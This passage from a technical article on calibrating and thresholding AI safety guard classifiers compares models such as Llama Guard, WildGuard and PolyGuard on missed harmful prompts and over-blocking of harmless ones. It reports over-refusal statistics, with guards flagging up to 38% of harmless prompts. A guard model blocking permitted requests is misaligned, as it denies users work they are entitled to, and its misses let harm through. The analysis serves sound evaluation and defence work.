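The trained guards do better on the answered requests either way. On the unseen benchmarks, the untrained guard does at least as well with fewer XSTest false positives, though it flags more of WildChat. The held-out requests are more like the training data than the other benchmarks are, because they come from the same three sources and Karne produced their versions in the same way. The jump from 24% to 89% is therefore probably larger than a developer would see on new kinds of attack.

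Llama Guard 3 showed the same pattern with larger side effects. Training on three versions of the harmful requests raised its H on answered requests from 5% to 99%, but it then flagged 38% of less explicit harmless prompts. When the training data also included harmless prompts at all three levels, H was 91% and the model flagged 1.3% of the less explicit harmless prompts, but it blocked 30% of XSTest's safe prompts.

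### The default threshold of 0.5

Many evaluations use a threshold of 0.5 instead of setting one using benign traffic. A threshold of 0.5 gives the fewest errors if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about half of the prompts scored 0.5 are harmful. *Safety Reconstructed* reports the average gap between confidence and accuracy for several guards over seven datasets, along with the share of PHTest prompts that each guard passes at 0.5. PHTest, like XSTest, contains harmless prompts that look dangerous.

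| Guard | Average gap, in points | Gap on XSTest | Gap on OpenAI Moderation | PHTest prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 8.8 | 5.3 | 16.0 | 87.9% |
| WildGuard | 10.9 | 3.3 | 20.6 | 77.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8 | 7.9 | 26.9 | 80.2% |

The gap varies more between datasets than between guards, so a guard's calibration on one dataset is a poor guide to its calibration on another. The gap also affects verdicts. On ToxicChat, Qwen3Guard ranks prompts better than LLaDA-Guard (area under the precision-recall curve of 0.90 against 0.85) but has a lower F1 at a threshold of 0.5 (0.69 against 0.78). A different threshold would probably raise Qwen3Guard's F1. The test used Qwen3Guard's strict mode, which counts "controversial" prompts as unsafe.

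Applying a threshold of 0.5 to LLaDA-Guard's score also assumes that half of all inputs are harmful. The model estimates how probable the prompt's words are if the prompt is unsafe and how probable they are if it is safe, instead of predicting a verdict word. The difference between the two log-probabilities estimates ln L(x), the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and the sigmoid turns it into a score. This score equals the probability of harm only if harmful and benign inputs are equally common. When harm is rarer, the score is too high, as it is for a guard trained on equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts.

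A small average gap does not ensure a sensible balance between H and B either. In *Safety-Flag*, OLMo-2-7B had the smallest gap of the five ranked models, 12.7 points, but missed over half of the harmful content. Temperature scaling shrank the general-purpose models' gaps by a factor of 2.8 to 6 without changing any verdicts. Dividing a logit by a positive constant can't change its sign, so every score stays on the same side of 0.5. A model that flags too much needs a higher threshold instead.

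### Maximising F1

Another common method is to choose the threshold with the highest F1 on a labelled test set. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that if the scores are calibrated, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the highest achievable F1.

The reason is easiest to see from the formula

F1 = 2 · (harmful prompts flagged) / (all harmful prompts + all prompts flagged)

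Suppose the guard flags one more prompt, which is harmful with probability s. On average, the numerator of F1 grows by 2s and the denominator by 1. F1 rises if 2s is greater than its current value, so the prompt is worth flagging when s is above F1/2. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) reaches the same result by setting the derivative of F1 to zero. Since F1 can't exceed 1, this threshold can't exceed 0.5.

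When harmful prompts are rare, even a good guard has a low F1, so the threshold that maximises F1 is low too. The probabilities of harm are also lower, so the guard doesn't necessarily block more. The example with four kinds of prompt shows what happens to the operating point when the guard assigns each kind its true probability of harm.

| Harmful share of test set | Best F1 | Threshold | Kinds blocked | H | False positive rate |
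|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | 0.94 | 0.47 | all but everyday requests | 95% | 20% |
| 10% | 0.74 | 0.37 | open requests and dangerous stories | 80% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 0.09 | 0.04 | open requests only | 50% | 1% |

Every row uses the same guard and the same prompts, but the proportion of harmful prompts differs. This alone moves the false positive rate at the threshold that maximises F1 from 1% to 20%. A developer who maximises F1 on a mostly harmful test set will therefore get a guard that blocks far too much ordinary traffic.

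The 74% in the first row is the harmful share in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, which used 720 harmful and 250 benign prompts. Jev is a model that returns a probability for a judgement the developer specifies. Its best F1 was 0.971, at a threshold of 0.60, but a guard that blocks everything would have an F1 of 0.85 on the same prompts. Lipton and colleagues prove that if a guard's scores carry no information, blocking everything is the best policy under F1, however rare harm is.

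Half of 0.971 is about 0.49, which is lower than 0.60. Either Jev's scores are somewhat too high for this mix of prompts, or the difference could be due to chance, because few prompts had mid-range scores.

On the same data, capping refusals of benign prompts at 10% gave a threshold of 0.51, and capping them at 4% gave 0.765. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and benign prompts, was highest at 0.74. At the default threshold of 0.5, the model answered 2.4% of harmful prompts, and the system refused 10.8% of benign ones. All the benign prompts came from XSTest, so these results don't show how many ordinary prompts Jev would block.

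Under F1, replacing a guard with a better one also changes the implied weight of blocking an honest user, even if the users stay the same. When the weights of the two errors are fixed, the cutoff for the likelihood ratio depends only on those weights and the base rate. With F1 it also depends on how good the guard is, because a better guard has a higher F1 and so a higher threshold.

### Eighteen guards as shipped

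Developers who download a guard often use its verdicts without setting a threshold. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guards this way on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts, 57% of them unsafe. The candidates for safe prompts came from WildChat, and those for unsafe prompts came from S-Eval.

The guards had very different operating points. ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 2 blocked safe prompts much more often than they missed unsafe ones. Llama Guard 3 8B, Llama Guard 4, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard did the opposite. PolyGuard 8B was the most balanced, with a miss rate of 9.6% and a false positive rate of 9.1%, and had the highest F1, 0.91. Blocking every prompt would give an F1 of about 0.7, and five of the 18 guards scored lower than that.

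A good balance between the two rates on a test set where over half the prompts are unsafe is a poor guide to performance in deployment. PolyGuard's false positive rate is nine times the 1% that Karne allowed, and the safe prompts in both cases come largely from WildChat. Comparing verdicts at the guards' shipped thresholds also can't show which guard ranks prompts best, since a guard that ranks prompts well but has a badly placed threshold can score lower than one that ranks them less well.

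The same guard can block too much in one evaluation and miss too much in another. Wu and colleagues describe ShieldGemma as severely overcautious, yet in *Safety Reconstructed* its 2B version passed 97.5% of PHTest's harmless prompts at a threshold of 0.5 and had an F1 of only 0.17 on ToxicChat. WildGuard missed too many harmful prompts in *TRACE* but blocked 23% of PHTest. The testers used different prompts, and they may also have given each guard different instructions or turned its output into a verdict differently.
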